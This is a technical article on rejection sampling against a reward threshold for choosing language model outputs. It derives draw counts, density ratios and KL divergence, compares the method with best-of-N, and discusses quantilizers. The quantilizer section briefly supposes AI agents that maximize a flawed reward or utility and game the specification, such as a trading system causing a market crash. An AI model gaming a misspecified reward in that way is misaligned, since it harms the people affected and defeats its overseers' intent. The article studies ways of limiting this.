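# Rejection sampling against a reward threshold for selecting language model responses

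## Sampling until a response scores high enough

Threshold sampling is a way to choose which of a language model's possible responses to return. A program samples a response to a prompt and scores it. If the score reaches a threshold, the program returns the response; otherwise, it discards the response and samples another. The procedure doesn't change the model, and all the extra computation happens when the model is used. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys many procedures of this kind, in which a larger program calls a language model as a component and can treat it as a black box.

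Sampling again is useful only because a language model can give different responses to the same prompt. The model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a complete response y given the prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. To sample from it, a program picks each token at random according to its probability until the response ends, so two samples for the same prompt will usually differ.

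The base model is the language model that generates the responses, before any selection. Its sampling settings matter as much as its weights. One of these settings is temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities. For selection, the same weights at a different temperature are a different base model. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, shows that temperature changes how good the best of several responses is. For one version of the chat model, the best temperature for sampling 10 to 100 responses was between 1.2 and 1.3, and it shifted as training went on.

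### What the score measures

A score, or reward, is a number assigned to one response to a prompt. It can come from a reward model, a classifier or a test, and its meaning depends on the source.

A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons between responses. The one in *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's system for answering questions with the help of a web browser, learned from about 16,000 comparisons and gives each answer a single score. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. The difference between two scores is the log-odds that human labelers prefer one answer to the other, so a one-point lead corresponds to a preference of about 73% and a two-point lead to about 88%. Adding 5 to every score would change none of these predictions, so a threshold of 1.5 is meaningful only for a particular reward model. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*,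 Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) fix the zero point by giving a baseline response a score of 0 and measuring every other response against it.

A classifier returns a probability, from 0 to 1, that a response belongs to some class. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) warn that a text with a toxicity score of 0.7 need not be more toxic than one with a score of 0.5, because the higher score means only that the classifier is more certain the text is toxic. A threshold on such a score therefore sets a required level of certainty. When lower scores are better, as with toxicity, one can use 1 minus the score so that higher is better. Learned verifiers for mathematics similarly return the probability that a solution is correct.

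A pass/fail test returns only 1 or 0. For example, it might check whether a program passes all its test cases or whether a string is valid JSON, a common data format. Any threshold above 0 and up to 1 then selects the same responses, so the threshold doesn't need tuning.

### The procedure

The inputs are a base model, a prompt x, a score r(x, y), a threshold τ and, optionally, a cap K on the number of draws.

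1. Draw a response y from the base model.
2. Compute its score r(x, y).
3. If r(x, y) ≥ τ, return y and stop.
4. If there is a cap and this was draw number K, return a fallback and stop.
5. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Suppose the threshold τ is 2.0 and the first four responses score −0.4, 1.1, 0.3 and 2.2. The program returns the fourth without drawing a fifth, which might have scored higher. Each draw uses the same prompt, and the model gets no information about the rejected responses.

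Without a cap on the number of draws, sampling never ends if no possible response reaches the threshold. Welbl and colleagues call the uncapped procedure "threshold-based rejection sampling", and they accept each failing response with a tiny probability ε so that sampling eventually ends. They point out that if ε is one in a hundred million, some prompts could still need a hundred million draws. For their toxicity experiments, they instead drew at most four continuations, stopping at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none scored that low, they used the least toxic of the four.

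Even this short loop greatly reduced toxicity in automatic measurements. Welbl and colleagues drew 25 continuations for each prompt and counted the prompts with at least one continuation that a second classifier, not used for filtering, rated toxic. The share fell from 44% to 5% for non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 31% for toxic ones. How often an acceptable response turns up therefore depends a good deal on the prompt.

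Developers can use a threshold to filter replies before a user sees them, as in that experiment. A coding tool can run the same loop with tests as the score, generating programs until one passes. Developers also use thresholds to select training data, keeping every sampled response that qualifies instead of stopping at the first. *B-STaR* (2024), a method for training a model on its own reasoning, selects data this way with a reward cut-off.

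### The statistical method behind it

Accept-reject sampling is an older and more general statistical procedure for drawing from a target distribution q that is easy to describe but hard to sample. It uses a second distribution g that is easy to sample, and a constant M large enough that M·g(y) is at least q(y) for every y. Each attempt draws y from g and a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, then accepts y if u ≤ q(y) / (M·g(y)). Otherwise the procedure starts again. The accepted draws follow q exactly, because y is drawn with probability g(y) and accepted with probability q(y) / (M·g(y)), and the product of the two is q(y)/M, which is proportional to q. This product sums to 1/M over all y, so an accepted draw takes M attempts on average. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Acceptance rejection method* credits the procedure to John von Neumann, whose *Various Techniques Used in Connection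 With Random Digits* (1961 in the collected works) is about supplying random numbers to fast computing machines.

Threshold sampling is a special case. The easy distribution is the base model π, and the target is the base model restricted to responses that reach τ. Let p, the acceptance probability, be the chance that a single draw reaches the threshold. To make the restricted distribution add up to 1, one divides by p:

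q(y | x) = π(y | x) / p if r(x, y) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The ratio of q to π is then 1/p for every response that reaches the threshold and 0 for every other response, so the smallest constant that works is M = 1/p. With this M, the acceptance probability is 1 for responses that reach the threshold and 0 for the rest, so the program doesn't need the uniform random number u. It also doesn't need to know p or the probability of any response, because it only has to compare the score with τ. Welleck and colleagues give valid JSON as their example. A program can sample from the model's distribution over valid JSON strings by drawing strings and discarding the invalid ones, even though nobody can list all the valid strings or add up their probabilities.

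*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the same formula with the inequality reversed. To find bad outputs, the paper multiplies the model's distribution by an indicator that is 1 when the reward falls below a threshold. It describes exact sampling from such a target as generally intractable and uses approximations. This is consistent with the argument above, because drawing until an output qualifies is exact but takes 1/p draws on average, which can be too many to be practical when such outputs are rare.

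### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

"Rejection sampling" is another name for accept-reject sampling, and it would be a natural name for the threshold procedure too. In papers on language models, however, it usually means best-of-N, which draws a fixed number N of responses and returns the one with the highest score, without using a threshold. *WebGPT* uses the heading "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)" for a method that draws 4, 16 or 64 answers and keeps the one its reward model ranks highest. In *Llama 2*, "Rejection Sampling fine-tuning" means drawing K outputs for each prompt, keeping the highest-scoring one and training on it.

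Liu and colleagues note this usage and say that their own rejection sampling is the statistical kind, as does *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which gives *Llama 2* as an example of the usage. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, still has a section called "Best-of-N Search (Rejection Sampling)", on the grounds that the method rejects every response except the top one. In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his book on learning from human feedback, Lambert instead reserves the name for pipelines that go on to train the model on the selected responses, and calls best-of-N, which involves no training, a "close relative".

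*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) also confuses the terms, calling a pass/fail threshold "best-of-n". The paper applies statistical rejection sampling to mathematical reasoning. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the final answer hardly varies, so the acceptance probability is close to 1 or 0. The procedure in effect keeps every response with the correct answer, rather than picking the best one.

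Best-of-N and sampling until a response passes a fixed threshold are limits of very similar formulas. Liu and colleagues accept a response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the response's score, r_max is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted, and β controls how strict the rule is. As β approaches 0, the rule accepts only the highest-scoring response, which is best-of-N. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) applies a soft acceptance rule to segments of a response, but uses a preset reward threshold as the reference point instead of r_max, so the reference point doesn't depend on the other responses. As β approaches 0, this rule becomes a plain comparison with the threshold.

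A reader can tell which procedure a paper used, whatever the paper calls it, by checking whether the program could accept or reject one response without looking at any others. This is possible with a threshold but not with best-of-N, because the highest-scoring response among four may not be the highest among sixteen. Some methods combine the two. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) uses the term "best-of-N rejection sampling" for a rule that draws five pieces of reasoning, takes the highest-scoring one, and keeps it only if its score is above zero. In the paper's analysis, the zero cut-off rarely rejected anything and nearly all the benefit came from the ranking, so in practice this was best-of-N with a loose threshold.

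### How many draws it takes

If a prompt asks for a short summary of a news article, and the reward model scores 1 in 10 responses at or above the threshold, the acceptance probability is p = 0.1.

The first acceptance comes on draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail and draw k succeeds, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1) · p. This is the geometric distribution. Every run needs at least one draw, and with probability 1 − p that draw fails and the run starts over. The mean number of draws, m, therefore satisfies m = 1 + (1 − p)·m, so m = 1/p, which is 10 draws in the example.

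The number of draws per run varies widely around its mean of 10. The standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p, or about 9.5 for p = 0.1. The chance of needing more than k draws is 0.9^k, so the expected fraction of runs that finish within k draws is 1 − 0.9^k.

| Draws made | Runs that have returned a response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 28 | 95% |
| 44 | 99% |

The most likely number of draws is 1, and just over half of all runs finish within 7. About a third take more draws than the mean, and 5% take more than 28. These long runs pull the mean up to 10, and they probably matter more than the short ones for a service that has to answer while a user waits.

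If the acceptance probability p is known to be 0.1, the expected number of further draws is still 10 after 20 rejected summaries, because the draws are independent and p stays the same. If 0.1 was only a guess, 20 rejections are a reason to suspect that p is lower, since only 12% of runs at p = 0.1 begin with 20 rejections.

The acceptance probability depends on the prompt and the threshold. On a harder article, the same reward model and τ might accept 1 summary in 100. The mean would then be 100 draws, and 5% of runs would need more than 298.

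## Which responses a threshold lets through

Threshold sampling draws from the restricted distribution given earlier, which we call π_τ. It equals π(y | x)/p for responses that reach the threshold and 0 for the rest.

Because every accepted response has its probability divided by the same p, the relative odds of any two accepted responses stay as they were:

π_τ(y₁ | x) / π_τ(y₂ | x) = π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x).

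Once a response reaches the threshold τ, a higher score doesn't make the program more likely to return it. Suppose τ is 2.0 and two summaries of a news article score 2.0 and 5.0. If the base model is 20 times more likely to write the first, the program is also 20 times more likely to return the first. If the base model's summaries pass with probability p = 0.1 and no scores are tied, half of the accepted summaries score between the 90th and 95th percentiles of everything the base model writes, and only a tenth are in the top 1%.

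Unlike rejection sampling, other ways of enforcing a rule can change the relative odds of the responses that satisfy it. Suppose a response may not contain the word "bad". The model opens half of its responses with A and half with B, then writes "bad" in nine out of ten A responses and in no B responses. Among 100 draws, about 5 are clean A responses and 50 are clean B responses, so sampling until a response is clean returns an A response 1 time in 11. If a program instead blocked the word as the model writes, A responses would have to continue some other way, and half of the output would still be A responses.

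Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, study this problem for pass/fail constraints in general and treat the restricted distribution as the ideal. Ordinary fine-tuning can't reach it exactly, because it never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so a forbidden response always remains possible. They also prove a more general result that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, there are models and easily checked constraints for which no model that writes token by token in reasonable time has exactly the restricted distribution. Sampling and discarding does produce it, but requires extra draws.

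### Three measures of the change

The first measure is the density ratio π_τ(y | x)/π(y | x), the factor by which selection multiplies a response's probability. It is 1/p for every accepted response and 0 for every other, so if p = 0.1, no response becomes more than 10 times as likely.

The KL divergence from the base model is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, taken over the selected responses. All of them have the ratio 1/p, so the average is

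KL(π_τ ‖ π) = ln(1/p),

or 2.30 nats for p = 0.1. This is the smallest divergence that any method can achieve if it returns only responses that reach the threshold. To see why, let s be any distribution over such responses. On those responses π equals p · π_τ, and substituting this into the definition gives

KL(s ‖ π) = KL(s ‖ π_τ) + ln(1/p).

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when s is π_τ. Kim and colleagues define their ideal as the distribution that always satisfies the constraint and otherwise changes the base model as little as possible.

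KL(π ‖ π_τ), unlike KL(π_τ ‖ π), is infinite whenever the threshold excludes a response the base model can write, because π_τ gives that response zero probability. Accepting responses below the threshold with a small probability ε makes the divergence finite, and Welbl and colleagues show that this limits the rise in loss per token on an n-token text to ln(1/ε)/n.

If scores are continuous, ties have no effect, and the percentile of a base-model response is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A threshold that accepts a fraction p of responses keeps those with percentiles from 1 − p to 1, so their mean percentile is 1 − p/2, or 0.95 for p = 0.1. Ties change this result. If a pass/fail test passes 1 response in 10, exactly 90% of responses score lower than any passing one, so every accepted response has a percentile of 0.9.

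| Acceptance probability p | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.9995 |

Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the mean percentile by only 0.045 but multiplies both the largest density ratio and the mean number of draws by ten. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on how much the scores differ near the top, which percentiles don't show.

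### Quantilizers

The density ratio matters most when the score leaves something out. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied this problem for artificial agents in general. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility can do great harm if its utility function omits something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces her work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

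Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, and ranks the actions by expected utility. It then samples from the top fraction q of the distribution, keeping the relative odds within that fraction. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, samples from the best actions that together make up 10% of the base distribution's probability. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a maximizer that chooses only among actions the base distribution could produce.

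MIRI presents quantilization as a precise version of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. A rule that only requires a good enough option doesn't specify which one the agent picks, so the agent could follow it by building a maximizer, whose choice is usually good enough too. A quantilizer picks among acceptable options in proportion to the base distribution, so it rarely picks a strategy that is bizarre under that distribution.

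Taylor's main guarantee is about costs that the utility function omits. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, and let Q be the quantilizer's distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the fact behind the guarantee as a lemma: Q(y) is at most π(y)/q for every y. Multiplying by c(y) and adding over all y gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ (π(y)/q) · c(y) = E_π[c] / q.

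A q-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or measures it. For example, if 1 in 1,000 of the base model's summaries contains an invented quotation, then at most 1 in 100 of a 0.1-quantilizer's summaries does. The rate reaches 1 in 100 only if every summary with an invented quotation is in the top tenth by score. If the invented quotations are unrelated to the score, the rate stays at 1 in 1,000.

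Limiting the density ratio is also the only way to get such a guarantee for every possible cost function. If a method multiplied some response's probability by more than 1/q, then with a cost of 1 for that response and 0 for all others, the expected cost would also rise by more than a factor of 1/q. Among the methods that respect the limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. It gives the highest-scoring responses as much probability as the limit allows, works down until the probabilities add up to 1, and gives the rest none. *When to use quantilization*, an explanation of Taylor's proofs, concludes that each value of q gives the most utility available for a given level of protection.

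Threshold sampling is one way to build a quantilizer. If a fraction q of the base model's responses to a prompt score at least τ, then p = q and π_τ is the q-quantilizer's distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer. Tied scores need a small adjustment. For example, if 8% of responses score above τ and another 4% score exactly τ, a 0.1-quantilizer accepts each tied response with probability 1/2.

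A fixed score threshold can correspond to a different quantilizer for each prompt. If it accepts 1 summary in 10 for an easy article and 1 in 100 for a hard one, it is a 0.1-quantilizer on the first and a 0.01-quantilizer on the second. The multiplier on hidden costs is then 10 for the easy article and 100 for the hard one, so the guarantee is weakest on prompts where the base model's responses rarely pass the threshold.

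### When the guarantee is weak

A multiplier of 1/q is reassuring only if the flaw is rare in the base model's responses. If the base model writes code with a security hole once in 200 programs, then at q = 0.1 at most 1 in 20 accepted programs can have one. At q = 0.005 the limit is 100%. The multiplier guarantees nothing about any flaw that the base model produces at a rate of q or more, because every accepted response could have it.

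Rare outputs can also dominate the expected cost. Suppose one response in a million does 10 million dollars of damage and the others do none. The base model's expected cost is 10 dollars per response, and a 0.01-quantilizer's could be as high as 1,000 dollars. The inequality still holds, but it would reassure few operators. A limited departure from the base distribution can be safe only if the base distribution is safe on average.

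A stricter threshold can raise the mean score while lowering the mean performance that can be guaranteed. Carey writes an action's true performance as its score plus a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, and the base distribution loses at most k to it on average, then the quantilizer's mean performance is at least its mean score minus k/q. If k is 0.05 and tightening q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the mean score from 2.5 to 3.5, the guaranteed mean performance falls from 2.0 to −1.5.

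The condition that the hidden part is never positive rules out hidden benefits. If these are allowed, large benefits and large harms may cancel out in the base distribution, and selection can keep the harms while discarding the benefits. Carey shows that a weaker guarantee still holds if hidden benefits have an upper limit. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, quantilizing has no guarantee. If only the harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from imitating the base distribution or from plain maximization, not from anything in between.

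Repeated use is another difficulty. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Over many responses, the multiplier stays at 1/p if the harms add up, but not if the harm comes from a combination of responses. Any particular pair of accepted responses to two independent prompts is up to 1/p² times as likely as under the base model, and for ten responses at p = 0.1 the multiplier is up to 10 billion. This might apply to a long program that a model writes in ten separately filtered pieces, since pieces that are harmless alone can be harmful together.

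Carey also tried quantilizers in three simple computer games, using records of human play as the base distribution and rewards that left out part of the real objective. In one game, the program controlled a hopping robot and was rewarded for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and travel. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the real objective than agents that maximized the reward. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) did much better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including video pinball, the game where the theory offered a guarantee. These quantilizers were neural networks trained to approximate the top fraction of the play records, which adds an error that threshold sampling avoids by drawing from the restricted distribution itself. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence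 about language models with a threshold.

### Acceptance that rises with the score

A threshold is one of many possible acceptance rules. Let a(y) be the probability that a program accepts response y after drawing it from the base model. Each draw produces y and accepts it with probability π(y | x) · a(y), so the program returns y with probability π(y | x) · a(y) / A, where A is the average of a over the base model's responses. The program makes 1/A draws on average. A threshold sets a(y) to 1 for responses that pass and 0 for the rest. A rule in which a(y) rises gradually with the score favors higher-scoring responses without excluding the others.

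One such rule has a close connection to training. When developers train a language model on human feedback, they often look for the distribution s that maximizes

E_s[r] − β · KL(s ‖ π).

The first term rewards high scores and the second penalizes distance from the base model. Here β is a positive number that sets the price of that distance. The solution is the exponentially reweighted distribution

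π_β(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. One can check this by rewriting the objective as β · ln Z − β · KL(s ‖ π_β), which is largest when s equals π_β.

Liu and colleagues sample from this distribution using the acceptance probability exp((r − r_max)/β). Multiplying π by this probability gives π · exp(r/β) times a constant, which cancels on division by A. In the ideal case, the accepted responses therefore follow the target distribution of KL-regularized training, without any training. Liu and colleagues use these responses to make comparison pairs for training a model.

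β is in the same units as the score. If one response scores 1 higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and 7.4 for β = 0.5. A very large β lets nearly every response through. Liu and colleagues recommend a small β if the reward model is accurate and a larger one if it isn't. On summaries of Reddit posts they tried 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and the model trained with β = 0.5 had the highest win rate. They measured win rate with the same reward model that had selected the responses. This should, if anything, have favored the lower values, so the result is decent evidence that selecting as strictly as possible by score isn't best for making training data.

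To see how this differs from a threshold, suppose the base model's summaries score 0, 1, 2 or 3, with the probabilities in the second column.

| | Base model | Threshold at 2 | Gradual, β = 1 | Gradual, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 50% | 0% | 15% | 2% |
| Score 1 | 30% | 0% | 24% | 7% |
| Score 2 | 15% | 75% | 32% | 26% |
| Score 3 | 5% | 25% | 29% | 65% |
| Mean score | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.76 | 2.55 |
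| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 1.61 | 0.53 | 1.65 |
| Mean draws | 1 | 5 | 5.9 | 13 |

The threshold and the gradual rule with β = 0.5 have about the same KL divergence from the base model, but the gradual rule has the higher mean score because its distribution, π_β, has the highest expected score of any distribution with the same KL divergence or less. However, 9% of the gradual rule's output scores below 2. The gradual rule also makes a summary that scores 3 much more likely, at 13 times its probability under the base model, compared with 5 times for the threshold.

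For both rules, the largest density ratio equals the mean number of draws, because a response that the program always accepts becomes 1/A times as likely. The threshold has a lower largest ratio than the gradual rule with β = 1, and a higher mean score. The choice between them therefore depends partly on whether the concern is the average change across responses or the largest change for any one response. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a few responses become far more likely. The largest density ratio limits how much more likely any response can become, and Taylor's guarantee requires such a limit.

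The ratio is also harder to predict for the gradual rule. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives an upper limit of exp(2B/β) for scores between −B and B (it writes β as λ). In the example with β = 0.5, this limit is 403, but the actual ratio is 13. With a threshold, counting acceptances gives an estimate of 1/p.

The threshold depends only on the order of the scores relative to τ, while the gradual rule depends on the size of the differences between scores. If the scores and τ are all positive, squaring them leaves the same responses above the threshold but changes the exponential weights. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the gradual rule, because the constant cancels out of r − r_max, but τ has to shift by the same amount to let the same responses through.

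### Guessing the highest score

The gradual rule needs r_max, the highest score that any response to the prompt could get. Because no one can list all the possible responses, Liu and colleagues draw 64 and use the highest score among them. Their samples therefore follow π_β exactly only in the limit of infinitely many candidates.

If the guess for r_max is too high, sampling takes longer, but the distribution of accepted responses stays correct because every acceptance probability shrinks by the same factor. With β = 0.5, a guess that is 1 point too high multiplies the mean number of draws by 7.4. Even with the right r_max, sampling can take many draws because the ratio between the target and base distributions can be huge. *Iterative Preference Learning* notes that for high-dimensional data, this ratio often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which makes acceptance rates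 very low.

A guess R that is too low changes the result. The formula gives responses that score above R a probability greater than 1, so the program always accepts them. It therefore treats every score above R as if it were R, and those responses keep the relative odds they had under the base model, as they would above a threshold. In the earlier example, with β = 0.5 and a guess of 2, the mean number of draws falls from 13 to 4, but the share of summaries that score 3 falls from 65% to 20%.

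Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, turn this error into a method, which they call quasi-rejection sampling. Let P(y) be the target before anyone divides it by its total, here π(y | x) · exp(r/β), and let C be any positive constant (they write β for it, but it isn't the β of the training objective). The program accepts y with probability

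min(1, P(y) / (C · π(y | x))).

The accepted responses then follow a distribution proportional to the smaller of P(y) and C · π(y | x). If C is at least as large as P/π everywhere, this is ordinary accept-reject sampling and is exact. A smaller C speeds up sampling but flattens the peaks of the target. For the gradual rule, C = exp(R/β), so choosing C amounts to guessing r_max.

The method is useful because one can measure how far its output distribution is from the target. Eikema and colleagues use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They prove that the distance between the target and the actual output is at most the target's probability of responses for which P/π exceeds C. In the summary example with a guess of 2, those responses are the summaries that score 3. The target gives them a probability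 of 0.65, so the distance is at most 0.65, and its true value is 0.45. In practice one estimates both the distance and the acceptance rate from a batch of base-model responses, then picks C according to how many draws one is willing to make.

Quasi-rejection sampling works even when no finite constant C would make it exact. Eikema and colleagues used it to sample from a Poisson distribution with mean 11 by drawing from one with mean 10. The ratio between the two grows without limit, which rules out exact accept-reject sampling. The method still came within a total variation distance of 0.0001 of the target while accepting a quarter of its draws. This case is easy because the two distributions are nearly the same. A language model whose good responses are rare would need a much larger C for the same accuracy.

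*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses the same capped acceptance probability in its proofs, but allows the proposal distribution and the constant to change between draws. It bounds the total variation distance for this version too, with a fixed budget of n draws.

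## Comparison with best-of-N

Threshold sampling draws responses until one reaches a minimum score, so the number of draws varies, whereas best-of-N draws a fixed number of responses and returns the highest-scoring one, whatever its score.

Suppose again that 1 in 10 of the base model's summaries reaches the threshold. The first ten summaries all miss it with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. When that happens, best-of-10 returns a summary that scores below the threshold, while threshold sampling keeps drawing.

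In the other 65% of runs, threshold sampling stops at the first summary that passes, while best-of-10 draws all ten and may find a better one.

### The distribution that best-of-N produces

With continuous scores, percentiles are uniform, so the highest of N percentiles is below u with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the returned response's percentile:

N · u^(N−1).

The base model's density is 1 at every percentile, so this expression is also the ratio of the best-of-N density to the base model's. Best-of-10 makes a response at the top 10 times as likely as under the base model, one at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and one at the median about a fiftieth as likely. Only responses above about the 77th percentile become more likely. A threshold with p = 0.1 makes every response in the top tenth 10 times as likely and excludes the rest.

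The mean percentile is the integral of u · N · u^(N−1), which is N/(N+1), or 0.909 for N = 10. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive the same result without calculus in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If N + 1 responses are drawn from the base model and best-of-N selects from N of them, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the selected response beats the remaining one with probability N/(N+1).

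The mean percentile is therefore a win rate, the chance that the selected response outscores a new response sampled from the base model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prefer win rate to mean score because preference comparisons give only the order of responses. Any increasing transformation of the scores preserves that order but can change which method has the higher mean.

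Applying the definition of KL divergence to best-of-N's density ratio gives

KL = ln N + (N − 1) · E[ln u].

Under the density N · u^(N−1), the average of ln u is −1/N, so

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

or 1.40 nats for N = 10. A threshold with p = 1/N has a KL divergence of ln N, which is higher by (N − 1)/N, always less than 1 nat.

Because u^(N−1) is never more than 1, best-of-N never makes a response more than N times as likely as the base model does. Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers therefore also applies to best-of-N, so the expected value of any hidden cost is at most N times its expected value under the base model. Best-of-N can return a bad response only if it draws one, and the chance of drawing one in N samples is at most N times the chance in a single sample.

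### Ties and very likely responses

When several responses share a score, the density above is no longer exact. Let F be the share of base-model responses that score at or below a given value, and F₋ the share that score below it. Best-of-N returns a response with that score with probability F^N − F₋^N. The same formula applies to a single response that the base model writes often, because repeated draws of it tie with each other.

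Beirami and colleagues show that in these cases ln N − (N − 1)/N is an upper bound on the KL divergence, although earlier papers had used it as the exact value. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better response, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

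The error is small when every response is improbable. If no response has a probability above δ, and no two responses tie, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 40 and δ = one in a million, this bound is about 0.003 nats. Long answers to open questions probably meet this condition, but short factual answers may not. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B, Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at N of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?". Because the formula can be too high, published curves that plot win rate against it make best-of-N look, if anything, slightly worse than it is. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula only as an upper bound when it relates best-of-N to the best KL-regularized distribution for long outputs.

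Ties also change the mean percentile. If a tie counts as half a win, N/(N+1) becomes an upper bound on best-of-N's win rate, while the threshold's win rate of 1 − p/2 stays exact. Ties caused by rounding make little difference. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) used pools of 960 stored rewards per prompt, and rounding had left only 6% to 40% distinct values on average, depending on the models and data. For N of 80 or more, best-of-N's mean percentile was still within about 0.001 of N/(N+1).

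The two methods differ much more when the reward is a pass/fail test. Suppose 1 in 10 programs passes. Best-of-10 returns a passing program 65% of the time, which gives a win rate of 0.776 and a KL divergence of 0.89 nats, compared with 0.909 and 1.40 nats when rewards have no ties. Threshold sampling always returns a passing program and has a win rate of 0.95. Best-of-10 also wastes draws because it keeps sampling after a program passes, when no later program can score higher.

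### Equal draws and equal quality

The table matches thresholds to best-of-10 and best-of-40 in three ways, assuming continuous scores. The mean number of draws and the largest density ratio share a column because the two are equal under each rule.

| Rule | Mean draws and largest density ratio | Mean percentile | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 |
| Threshold with equal draws (p = 0.1) | 10 | 0.950 | 2.30 |
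| Threshold with equal mean percentile (p = 0.182) | 5.5 | 0.909 | 1.70 |
| Threshold with equal KL (p = 0.246) | 4.1 | 0.877 | 1.40 |
| Best-of-40 | 40 | 0.976 | 2.71 |
| Threshold with equal draws (p = 0.025) | 40 | 0.988 | 3.69 |
| Threshold with equal mean percentile (p = 0.049) | 20.5 | 0.976 | 3.02 |
| Threshold with equal KL (p = 0.066) | 15.1 | 0.967 | 2.71 |

With an average of 10 draws per prompt, rejection sampling selects responses with a mean reward percentile of 0.95, compared with 0.909 for best-of-10. It does better because it uses fewer draws on prompts where a good response comes early and more on prompts where one comes late. Best-of-10 always draws ten responses, even when the first is excellent or all ten are poor.

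One can also hold quality fixed and compare costs. A threshold matches best-of-N's mean percentile when 1 − p/2 = N/(N+1), which gives p = 2/(N+1) and a mean of (N+1)/2 draws. The share of draws saved is

1 − (N+1)/(2N) = 1/2 − 1/(2N).

The saving is 45% for N = 10 and 48.75% for N = 40, and approaches one half as N grows. The calculation assumes that the operator already knows the score that corresponds to p = 2/(N+1) for each prompt. A program that must estimate that score as it draws will save less, and *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) measured savings of 15% to 35%.

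### Why no rule does better at the same density ratio

As with quantilizers, a threshold with p = 1/M gives the highest mean score of any rule that makes no response more than M times as likely. To prove it, let s be any distribution that respects this limit, so that s(y) ≤ M · π(y) for every response y. The threshold's distribution π_τ equals M · π(y) for responses that reach τ and 0 for the others. Then for every y,

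(r(y) − τ) · (π_τ(y) − s(y)) ≥ 0.

If y reaches the threshold, neither factor is negative, because s(y) can't exceed M · π(y). If y falls short, the first factor is negative and the second is at most 0, because π_τ(y) is 0. Now add over all y. Both distributions sum to 1, so the terms with τ cancel, leaving

E_π_τ[r] ≥ E_s[r].

The same steps work with percentiles in place of scores. Best-of-N stays within the limit M = N but reaches it only at the very top of the distribution, so its quality is lower than it could be with the same largest ratio.

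The proof also settles the comparison when both methods make the same number of draws on average. Suppose a rule draws complete responses from the base model, makes M draws on average and returns one of them. Its decision to stop can't depend on future draws, so by Wald's identity (a standard result about random sums), a given response y appears M · π(y) times on average. The rule can return y only if y appears, so it returns y with probability at most M · π(y). Every such rule therefore satisfies the density limit, and none can have a higher mean score than the threshold with p = 1/M.

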